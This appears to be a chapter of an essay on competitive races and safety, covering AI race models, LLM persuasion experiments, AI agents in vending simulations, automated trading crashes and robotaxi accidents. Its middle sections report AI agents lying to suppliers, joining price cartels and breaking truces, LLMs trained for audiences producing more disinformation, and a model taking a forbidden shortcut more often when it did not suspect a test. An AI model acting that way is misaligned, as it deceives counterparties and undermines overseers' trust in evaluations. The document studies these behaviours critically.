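The 2013 model assumes that the race ends when one team wins. In practice the losers may also build and test dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that the race gets more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities, if enmity is 0.5 and both states contribute equally to overall safety, each chooses a quarter less safety than if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it was already at the maximum.

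A race that continues over time can also reverse the rule that a big lead is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. The state that is behind avoids the risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. But a state that expects to lose by being careful has little reason to be careful, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing an earlier version of this work, report that a larger gap brings more risk when hostility is high.

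People behave similarly in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players choosing between safe steps and faster, unsafe ones would respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe steps. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a danger to everyone.

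The course of the race depends on who an accident harms. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones avoid that expense and move faster. Only the unsafe developers bear the risk of disaster, so one of them can ruin itself and leave the race to its careful rivals. Most business failures look more like this than like a global disaster. Klarna, for example, bore the consequences of its own mistake, and its competitors could learn from it. Competition is most dangerous where the harm falls on people outside the firm, or on everyone.

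The 2013 model also assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Suppose instead that it lowers the score by only half a unit, because precautions take little effort or because they also make the product more reliable. The same reasoning then gives the leader a safety level of 2D/e. With a lead (D) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, safety doubles to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%, even though the teams are as hostile as before. If safety doesn't lower the score, there is no race to the bottom. Whether safety slows a company down or helps it sell is therefore one of the main things to look for in the cases.

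### Whether racing pays at all

The teams in the 2013 model can't choose not to build the AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace criticised people who fear AI for often overlooking that option. They propose to build a safer machine before someone else builds a dangerous one, when they could try to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she added that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she grants that companies and states are obviously hurrying, but argues that this doesn't prove hurrying is good for them, even if they are selfish.

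The objection is that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Grace with the point and sets out the four payoffs that determine whether the race is one. An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a country values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.5, a catastrophe at 0, and a world in which nobody builds the AI at 0.7. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

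| What happens | Value to the country if the risk of catastrophe is 20% | Value if the risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only this country races | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Only the rival races | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both race | 0.60 | 0.45 |

At a 20% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 0.6 each, when they could have had 0.7 each by holding back. At a 40% risk, a country should race if it expects its rival to race, but hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, because racing alone would leave it worse off. The switch between these two cases comes at a 30% risk. If a second racer made the race more reckless and raised the risk from 40% to above 60%, the country should stay out even if its rival raced.

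*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the state that loses the race may end up subordinate to the winner. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that low risk keeps a race going indefinitely and high risk rules it out. But these results depend on what decision-makers believe about the risk. If one government thinks it is 5% and the other thinks it is 50%, the first has reason to race, and the second must then decide whether to follow a rival it considers reckless.

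The four payoffs also help to explain the conditions for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. They name five:

- High trust: each side expects the other to cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful.
- Low exposure: a careful developer loses little if its rival turns out not to be.
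- Low advantage: a developer gains little by being the only careless one.
- Shared downside: both lose a lot if both are careless.

In the example, trust is enough to stop the race at a 40% risk. At 20%, a country that trusts its rival still gains by cheating, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine for racing alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think part of the work is correcting beliefs. They suggest challenging the idea that safety risks can be ignored, an excessive focus on getting more than a rival, and the belief that interests conflict more than they do.

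Sharing the gains can also change the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. States without nuclear weapons have a similar bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pact can be self-enforcing, because each side loses its benefits if it cheats. But when the prize for leading is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. If such a promise made a rival's victory less bad for the losers, it would lower e and allow more safety.

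### Language models trained to win an audience

Race models show what follows from their assumptions about people. Some researchers have begun to test a narrower question by experiment, namely how AI systems themselves behave once success depends on beating others. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. (Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

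El and Zou gave each language model 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles, and had it write pairs of messages about them. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who compared the two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the language model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the language model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they tested the trained model against the untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

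The table gives the results for the second version. The gain is in percentage points above the 50% that an equal contest would produce.

| Task and harmful content | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harmful share, before and after | Llama: gain | Llama: harmful share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
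| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the language models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, the reported death toll went from 78 to 80.

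The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. For sales and elections, the abstract's figures combine gains and harms from different training runs, so they don't show how much harm came with the gains in any one trained model.

Success and deception did not always rise together. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's share of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its win rate barely changed. Llama's social media posts drew more attention with less disinformation than before. The harm also depends partly on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience's life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, popularity, populism and misleading sales pitches still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and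 encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulation gave a similar result, so the simulated customers predicted first impressions well. But neither group had bought the product. Real buyers can return a watch case that isn't silicone, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou accept that real users might know more and punish false claims, which would weaken the effect.

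It is also unclear how much competition contributed to these results. No rival in the experiment lowered its standards and forced others to follow. Each language model learned from the more popular of its own two messages, and a monopoly could train a model the same way to sell more through its advertising. The results are better evidence for Christiano's worry about easily measured targets than for the second step of the argument, in which rivals copy each other. They do give companies a reason to check what a system has learned as well as how much it sells. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable block for sales or social media.

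### AI agents running rival businesses

Experiments with AI agents come closer to real rivalry. The research company Andon Labs gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine, and tells it to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. In the "arena" version, several agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, that each ran the simulation alone six times and then competed against each other in four arena games.

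Competition in the arena lowered all three models' profits, as it does for people. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 to $10,530, Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930, and Claude Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094.

All three also deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and then told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The clearest examples, including this one, come from solo runs, where an instruction to maximise profit was enough to lead the agent to lie without any competitor.

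Rivals did create a new temptation to fix prices. The earlier Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for the Chinese model Kimi, and that it kept colluding after noting that price-fixing could be illegal. A cartel is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since each member earns more by undercutting the rest. The price agreements would have hurt customers, while an agreement to slow down in a safety race might protect the public. Competition law can treat both alike, which is the obstacle Critch pointed out.

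Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it every time, and earned less than Opus 5 had. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) likewise found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but was worse at making money. If better-behaved models generally earned less, buyers who looked only at profits would select for dishonest agents, as Hendrycks fears. But the highest earner in the solo runs, GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515 and never lied. Developers change many things between one model and the next, so a handful of runs can't isolate the effect of honesty on earnings.

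A simulation also leaves out most of the consequences of cheating. The suppliers can't sue, customers can't warn their friends, and nobody audits the accounts. Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), described an Andon Labs post about Claude Fable 5.2, which knew it was in the vending simulation and recalled details from the paper about that simulation. The model suspected that supplier bankruptcies were traps, and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. In a separate, tentative test, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that the same model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when a line in the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. An agent that behaves well in a simulated market may behave worse in a real one, and an agent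 that lies to imaginary suppliers may be treating the simulation as a game.

Andon Labs has since run a contest with real money, called *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three AI models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, bank accounts, advertising and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money over that period. GPT-6.2 Astra did the least and had the smallest average loss, $89. It made no sales and spent less than $70 per business on advertising. The contest was too short to show whether the businesses could have recovered, but over those few days, handing a whole company to an AI agent brought no advantage for a rival to copy.

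## Automated trading: the Flash Crash, Knight Capital and the race for speed

Financial markets are the oldest large case of competitors giving machines direct control of money. Trading firms were letting programs commit millions without human approval long before Andon Labs gave AI agents real money. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still arranged most trades, but markets in shares, futures, government bonds and currencies are now almost entirely electronic.

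Most of the programs in this case followed simple rules, such as selling a set amount whenever a price fell below a set level. They had little in common with modern AI and could not make plans or resist a shutdown, so the fifth step of the argument, in which people can no longer steer, needs other evidence. But the first four steps concern how firms behave, and firms faced much the same choices about these programs as they now face about AI agents: how much money to let them commit, whether to keep up with faster rivals, and which checks to drop. Markets also leave unusually good records, because exchanges log the messages that traders send them.

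### Races measured in microseconds

Delegating trading to computers clearly brought an advantage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, credit electronic trading with clear reductions in the cost of buying and selling, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms have kept racing to be faster since then, but the profits they compete for have little to do with making trading cheaper.

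Economists call this prize latency arbitrage. Suppose a trader in London offers shares at £10.00, and then prices in Chicago jump, making the shares worth £10.02. Fast firms rush to buy at £10.00 while the trader rushes to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the first to arrive takes the gain even if everybody saw the news at the same moment. That is why firms pay for microwave links between cities and for space next to exchanges, or even on their roofs.

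Ordinary market records show only the winner, which makes it hard to be sure that a race took place, as NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering 43 trading days in 2015 and including the attempts that failed. They counted a race when four things were true:

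- At least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- They all tried to trade, or some tried to trade while others tried to cancel an offer.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They acted at the "same time", meaning so close together that the second could not have been reacting to the first.

To apply the last condition, they took the time the exchange needed to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second). They then added 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction to an exchange update in their data, and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

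| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share (the 100 largest UK-listed companies) | 537, or about one a minute |
| Winner's lead over the first loser | Most often 5–10 microseconds; median 46, average 79 |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Value of an average race | About £2 |
| Total at stake per year | About £60 million in the UK and $5 billion in share markets worldwide (range $2.3–8.4 billion) |

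The worldwide figure is a rough estimate extrapolated from one exchange in 2015. The races in an average FTSE 100 share added up to 0.043 seconds a day, and more than a fifth of the trading happened in that time. The margins are so small that random delays inside the exchange's computers let the message that arrived second win about 4% of races.

No person can approve trades at this speed. A person needs about 200,000 microseconds to press a button after seeing a light come on, almost 7,000 times as long as the fastest program's 29 microseconds. A firm that asked an employee to approve each order would lose every race. Firms dropped the approval step because it was slow, as the third step of the argument predicts. People can still decide beforehand what a program may do, set limits that another program enforces, watch the totals and shut the system down, and a firm can do all of this well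 or badly.

The evidence on copying is more mixed. Six firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87% of them, so they were mostly beating each other, and firms without the latest technology had little chance. Slower firms still supplied 58% of the offers that racers took, and they and other investors bore the cost, which Aquilina and colleagues put at roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. These slower firms in London paid a small cost and stayed in the market, whereas companies that hold back in Critch's production web lose their place in the economy.

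### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% lost another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash jointly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their findings.

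Traders were already nervous that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of at least that size, the company had used human traders and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

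High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and hold little for long, were among the first buyers. At 2:41 they began to sell again. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, even though the market had not absorbed its earlier sales. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts back and forth, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their morning level.

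At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The CFTC described the purpose of this built-in pause in testimony soon after the crash. Many traders leave instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When the system detects a possible cascade, it pauses trading for five to ten seconds so that new orders can come in. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program went on selling until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the seller stopping.

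Trading in individual shares went worse because each firm had its own rules for pausing. Many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data. That was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected to use, and some shares traded for a penny, others for $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

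Some firms went back to manual trading during the crisis, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares. This supports the fourth step, since those firms still employed people who knew how to trade but no longer had enough of them to do the programs' work.

Competition is harder to blame for the crash itself. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records for the E-Mini, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and that they traded that day much as they had on the three days before. In a survey the study cites, however, over 80% of US retail advisers thought that overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading was the main contributor. The regulators traced the start to the fund's program, a crude tool chosen on a bad day, and did not find that the fund had been trying to keep up with a rival. Competition did contribute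 a lot to the speed of the other programs, which then left people only minutes to notice what was happening.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, nearly destroyed itself on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when Knight prepared for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which was due to open that morning.

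Knight wrote new code for the system that sent its customers' orders to the market. The code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

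Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders then reached the eighth server and triggered the old function, which kept buying and selling because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

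Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which set off Power Peg on those too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Within a year, its parent company had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

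Knight had people overseeing the system who could disconnect it, but they lacked an automatic limit, a meaningful alarm and a procedure for when to do so. An earlier accident could have prompted Knight to add these safeguards. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not review its other systems.

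It is unclear whether competition weakened oversight at Knight. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. A second technician could have done this quickly without slowing any trades, so the race for microseconds doesn't explain why Knight went without it. Deadline pressure might, since the SEC had approved the exchange's scheme on 3 July, less than a month before it opened, and a broker that missed the first day risked losing orders to others. But the SEC did not find that Knight had rushed, and carelessness fits the facts just as well.

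### A brake that stops everyone

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for the shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause for five minutes on every US market. In September the SEC extended the trial to about a thousand large companies and some funds. It also approved clearer rules on which mistaken trades the exchanges would cancel, because traders who could not predict which trades would be cancelled had been less willing to buy during the crash.

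In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight's failure came more than a year after the rule first took effect. Its compliance department had already reviewed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and concluded that Knight met the requirements. They had confirmed that the existing controls worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the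 accident had already cost the company. Knight therefore had both a strong financial reason and a legal duty to be careful, but these did not prevent the failure. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that other brokers need controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally, in effect a kill switch.

The record of trading pauses is better, though not perfect. The five-second pause in Chicago is the clearest success, and regulators concluded from it that a pause can give people time to think and programs time to reset. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide breakers stopped US share trading four times for 15 minutes each, and trading resumed each time. China's new breakers did worse in January 2016. They closed the market early on two of their first four trading days, as investors apparently hurried to sell before trading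 stopped, and the authorities then suspended them. Breakers can also miss slower faults. Knight's trades helped to move 37 share prices by more than 10%, but a move spread over 45 minutes may never reach 10% within any five-minute period.

Exchanges could halt trading for everyone at once because every order must pass through an exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. A firm that pauses alone loses business to those that keep trading, and if many firms pause separately, buyers disappear, as they did on 6 May. When the exchange pauses trading, no firm loses business to a rival. Regulators could require safety checks of every broker because brokers need permission to operate. If every broker has to run the same checks, the microseconds they take don't put compliant brokers at a disadvantage.

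The damage was also unusually easy to undo. The exchanges could cancel thousands of trades the same day and return buyers and sellers to their earlier positions, whereas the harm from a car crash can't be reversed this way. The exchanges also had a commercial reason to act, since investors who fear selling at a penny may take their money elsewhere.

None of this ended the race for speed. Exchanges could end it by collecting orders over a very short interval and matching them in a single auction, so that arriving a microsecond earlier would gain nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade at once, by 17%. Some exchanges have proposed short deliberate delays, called "speed bumps", but by 2021 regulators had reached no broad agreement on a response. Crashes cause widespread alarm, but few investors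 get angry about losing pennies on each trade, and the powerful firms that profit from speed have good reason to defend the current system.

### AI agents in finance in 2026

Modern AI has since entered the same markets. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes where firms use it in a June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Specialist trading firms and large asset managers adopted machine learning early, and its current uses include high-frequency trading. The board lists competitive position among the reasons for adoption, along with efficiency, better risk management and cheaper access to the technology. Banks use AI widely to detect fraud, process documents and assess credit risk, but they are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions, partly because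 its results can be hard to explain. Their caution suggests that not every firm copies the boldest one.

AI agents in finance mostly do supporting work so far. Firms use them for fraud detection, customer service and back-office tasks, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that major banks are increasingly building agents into payment processes. It also says that the limits of human review at scale shaped the Financial Stability Board's advice on oversight. Trading firms ran into the same limit years ago and used programs to enforce the rules that people had set.

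The board's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, is stricter than the draft. It calls for closer human oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Under one such trigger, Birch's larger payments would need a manager's sign-off. Firms set these triggers themselves, and the board's decisions are not legally binding. An agent's freedom to trade or pay without approval therefore depends on the firm's policy and on national law. In the United States, the market access rule covers a broker's orders whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent produced them.

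The board also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Knight's engineers could in principle have found Power Peg in the code and deleted it, whereas an agent that misreads its goal may have no single faulty line to remove. A hard spending limit would guard against either failure, provided that the agent cannot change it. But a bank with a low limit will handle some payments more slowly than competitors with higher ones, and voluntary guidance does not remove the resulting pressure to raise the limit. The pause in Chicago avoided this problem by stopping every trader at once.

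## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Developers usually start with a safety operator, an employee behind the wheel who watches the road and takes over when the software fails. Until the operator is removed, the company pays for both a driver and the computers, so every developer has a reason to remove the operator early. The software controls the steering and brakes, so a mistake can injure or kill.

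Three American companies took this step in different ways.

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of expansion | Founded its driverless unit in 2015 and was testing in five places by 2018 | Driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2022 and in three more cities by autumn 2023 | Began in 2009, reached a million driverless miles by early 2023 and 15 cities by late 2026 |
| Safeguards | Removed the second operator and switched off the car's original emergency braking | No operator in the car, with remote staff to assist | Closed-course trials and phased road tests before expanding |
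| What went wrong | A test car killed a pedestrian | A car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise did not point this out to regulators | Cars drove into closed freeway work zones |
| What followed | Nine months without road tests, and a sale in 2020 | Suspended permits, and the end of its owner's funding in 2024 | A freeway ban in California, while city service continued |

### Uber and the second operator

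On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they routinely encountered such people. The software changed its label for her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path.

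The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software did not warn the operator during that second. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently, and it hit her at 39 mph.

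Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, and left Volvo's braking on while its own software was driving.

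That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had a television show streaming on her phone, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Until autumn 2017, a second employee would have sat beside her, mainly to log events on a laptop. Uber then decided that a new tablet made logging simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The company told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year.

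This is good evidence for the third step of the argument, in which operators cut oversight because it is slow and costly. Uber removed a person from the car and said this helped it expand. The evidence that rivalry drove the decision is weaker. The NTSB mentioned no competitor in its findings, and a company without competitors would also like to cover more miles with the same staff. The NTSB put the operator's distraction first among the causes, and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

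Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

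### Cruise and what it told regulators

Cruise's worst accident happened after it had removed the operator. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. According to Fortune (2024), the car therefore began to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

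Cruise briefed officials the next day and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. According to Cruise's summary of a review it later commissioned, transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the grounds that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging, according to a company statement republished by TipRanks. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country.

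The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which carried out the review, found that Cruise's staff had not intended to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors (GM), which owned about 80% of Cruise. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the review's finding about intent.

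Cruise was clearly in a hurry. GM, its owner, had forecast $1 billion in revenue from it for 2025. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Within days, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet there after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. But the claim that the race against Waymo led to the faulty pull-over, or to the silence at the briefing, is an inference. Evidence of such a link would most likely be found in GM's demands on Cruise, and Smith notes that the review does not cover GM's internal discussions and contains almost nothing about its dealings with Cruise.

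The financial penalties were small. In January 2024, Fortune reported that the alleged cover-up could bring a fine of $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not run its business in California without them. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. A more careful Cruise would have faced these problems too.

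### Waymo's safety record and its freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. Automotive Fleet reported in 2018 that Waymo's executives planned to start driverless tests in a limited area and expand it as they gained confidence. Waymo did not announce its first million miles without anyone at the wheel until February 2023.

Waymo has grown much faster since then. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*) and had passed half a million by November 2026 (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It offered driverless rides in five cities in late 2025, by CBS News's count, and in 15 a year later (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

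Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It takes its crash data from reports that federal regulators require, and counts every crash regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police records from the cities where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

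By this method, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 crashes avoided. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses public data and releases a list of the crashes so that others can check its work. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo would still have an advantage of about 74%. The advantage varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

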